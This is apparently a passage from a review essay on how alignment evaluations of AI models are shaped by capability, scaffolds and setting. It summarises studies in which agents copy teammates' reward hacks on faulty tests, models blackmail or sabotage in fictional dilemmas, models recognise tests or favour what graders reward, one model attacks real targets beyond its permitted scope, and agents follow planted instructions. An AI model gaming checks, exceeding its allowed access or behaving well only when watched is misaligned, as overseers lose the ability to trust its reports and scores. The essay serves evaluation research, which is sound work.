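Some abilities make a model behave better. An agent that understands what its user means is less likely to delete the wrong files, and one that predicts the effects of a command is less likely to cause damage by accident. These gains carry over from tests to real use, so a developer can fairly count them as progress on safety. But they depend on the model trying to do what its user wants, and the same understanding would make a model with other aims more persuasive.

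Other abilities mainly help a model pass tests. A model can learn to answer the moral questions in ETHICS correctly without becoming any more likely to act on those answers. A model that recognises it is being tested, as GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 often did, can also score higher without necessarily behaving better in real use.

An agent can also appear restrained because it lacks a capability. The terminal agents carried out between 53% and 73% of the distractors in code comments, data files and command output, but only 11% of those in images, video and similar files. Mavali and colleagues suspect that the agents could not reliably read instructions in those formats. If so, an agent with better vision would get a worse score even if it were no more likely to follow the instructions it could read.

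These effects can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model misbehaves in 6% of sessions, always because it has misunderstood the user. A newer model misunderstands half as often, but it can get past restrictions that stopped the older model, and does so in another 3% of sessions. Both models score 6%, so the score shows no correlation with capability, even though the newer model's failures are more worrying. A low correlation between alignment and capability therefore doesn't prove that a test is free of capability effects.

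Testers can give a weaker model more help to check whether it behaves well only because it lacks the ability to misbehave. After older models failed to find loopholes in its training exercises, Anthropic gave weaker models much more computing time per attempt and better instructions. The weaker models then found more of the loopholes that newer models were exploiting.

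## Experiments that keep the model and change its setting

Extra computing time and better instructions changed what those weaker models found, although the models stayed the same. A model's alignment scores can also change with its setting. Customers run a model with instructions, tools and sometimes other AI agents that its developer's tests did not include. Several research groups have tested how far a model's behaviour in one setting carries over to another. They held the model fixed or controlled its training, then changed the setting.

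### One model under four sets of instructions

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, treat the behaviour of a deployed system as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

*M* is the trained model, *S* is the scaffold, and *C* is the context of use, such as the users, the kind of task and who checks the work. A test of *M* alone cannot determine *B* unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference. The paper's example is two medical assistants built on the same model, which a test of the model alone cannot distinguish. The first answers a question about a drug interaction immediately. The second has a scaffold that makes it ask about medical history, medications and allergies before it answers.

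To see whether this matters in practice, they gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered every prompt under four scaffolds, which makes 180 transcripts. The scaffolds here were just standing instructions: act as a plain chatbot, ask for missing information first, propose a plan and wait for approval, or help the user check the answer by stating uncertainty and assumptions. Two outside raters, who did not know which scaffold lay behind which transcript, graded each one from 0 to 2 on several measures. One measure was verification support, meaning how well the answer helps a user check it. These are the average grades on the 12 prompts that left out important information:

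| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask first | Plan first | Help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The checking scaffold raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 prompts and had no detectable effect on GPT-4o's. It also put Claude well ahead in the ranking, which Llama had led by a wide margin when the models ran as plain chatbots.

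The paper's title is a claim about what cannot be inferred in general, so one clear counterexample is enough to support it, and Claude's result is one. The sample is much weaker evidence of how often a test of the bare model would mislead. For GPT-4o, the plain-chatbot grade predicted the other three exactly. But with 12 prompts per scaffold, the margin of error on a difference for GPT-4o is roughly half a point, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and I would be wary of treating GPT-4o as immune to scaffolds.

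In an example conversation from the same paper, which was not part of the graded study, GPT-4o lists its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer when a scaffold prompts it to.

A bigger limitation is that the grades measure verification support, which is a kind of helpfulness, and a model could do well on it and still sabotage a project. The checking scaffold also asked for exactly what the raters were grading, so Claude's gain comes largely from following an instruction. Better evidence about misconduct comes from the hacking test in which clearer instructions about internet access made GPT-6 Astra far less likely to exceed its permitted scope. But bad conduct can also persist when the setting changes. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets both in a test that was online by mistake and in one where, as Anthropic notes, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

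Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 well-known benchmarks and found none that grades whether an answer helps the user check it. Most grade isolated answers. The audits in system cards go beyond that, but they too use settings that the developer chose.

### Agents that see a teammate cheat

A model's setting can also include other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could pass every test only by breaking these rules.

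Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

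That comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. It appears to come from teams whose records held the work of live teammates, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt the others as well. In a later experiment, Vaid decided what each agent would see:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
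| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. The 44% in the first row is also much higher than the 7% rate at which the model cheated alone. A likely cause is a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, with no teammate's work to copy. When team agents had an empty record and did not see the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

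In r = q × p, a teammate's accepted cheat can raise *q* because the code shows a working method, and *p* because the label suggests that cheating is acceptable. The acceptance sentence contains no method, so permission must matter, but the method seems to matter too. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

For a score taken from single agents, this means that a low rate can grow quickly in a team. Take 16 agents that each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, and a check that accepts every cheat. The chance that at least one of them cheats in the first round is

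1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%

If all the agents read the record and then cheat at Vaid's rates of 94% and 4%, about 66% will cheat in the second round. In practice, cheating clusters on particular problems, so the true figure would probably be lower. A single-agent test would still measure 7%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.6%. It may not hold for Claude models in general. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

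The spread of cheating also had limits. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, as did 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. A warning from an honest teammate helped if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated when it showed an accepted one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so these rates do not estimate how often agents would cheat in real workplaces.

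### Training that improves one test

A developer can also change a model's training and check whether better conduct in one test carries over to another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of these dilemmas.

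Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI declines to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

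A different set of examples, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked better. In these examples the model itself has no tools and nothing to gain. This set matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model trained on it did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

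These results are also relevant to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored perfectly on Anthropic's honeypots. Anthropic had trained it on synthetic dilemmas of this kind, so familiarity may have contributed to the score along with its recognition of tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on the dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

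Reasons generalize further than examples, possibly because many different rules fit the same set of good actions, and an explanation narrows them down. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

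Training aimed at benchmarks can also improve behaviour outside them. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, by trying to improve results on several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to improve the scores without improving the behaviour.

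Anthropic has remained cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments on older and smaller models, which showed that some training carries over further than other training. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make failures outside the tests harder to catch.

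### Good conduct for the grader's sake

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, creates a risk for alignment scores because the model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

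The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code and the developer prefers the opposite style. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is then

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it) − (rate when the developer wants it)

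If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20% (invented numbers), the gap is 50 points, so the model tends to side with the grader. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the developer would have a negative gap.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capability training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed near zero.

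The same happened in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or completed tasks, while the early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the o3 versions were not the released product, and the researchers had to implant the beliefs, so the study does not establish how strongly any current model seeks reward.

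If a model is reward-seeking, its score on an alignment test mostly reflects what it thinks the testers want. It could behave differently when it expects no grading, or when the grader seems to reward something else. Vaid's acceptance sentence may have worked similarly, since agents could learn from it what the automatic check would reward.

### An alignment profile instead of a score

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a model is aligned should publish an alignment profile with six fields. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. Here is one for Model K, an invented coding agent:

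| Field | Entry for Model K |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Interaction: coding sessions with many steps |
| Evidence about the model | Trained on examples and written principles; misbehaved in 1.2% of 3,000 audit sessions |
| Evidence about interaction | Asked about unclear requests in 70% of cases; help with checking its work not measured |
| Scaffold | The developer's coding software, the same in every session |
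| Context of use | Simulated users, one agent at a time, no internet, tasks of up to two hours |
| Scope of the claim | Model K working alone on short coding tasks, offline, with this software |

A customer who wants to run ten copies of Model K with a shared record and internet access can see from the profile that the 1.2% rate does not apply. The profile also shows what the customer would have to test to find the missing rate.

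Filling in more of the profile takes a lot of work. Combining four scaffolds, three levels of access and a choice between working alone and in a team gives 24 configurations. Testing each one with about 4,100 sessions, the size of Anthropic's September audit, would take about 98,400 sessions per model. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that good scaffolds also take considerable engineering, and the full study they propose would need human participants. A developer could reduce the work by testing only the configurations that customers use most or that could do the most damage.

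The main objection is that profiles make models hard to compare. If every deployment is different, a standard test of the model alone may be the only kind that every developer can run and repeat. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that comparability matters little if the test measures the wrong thing, and suggest running all models under the same few scaffolds. But in their own results, whether Claude or Llama came first depended on the scaffold. Publishing results separately for each scaffold would show readers such reversals, but would not identify a single best model.
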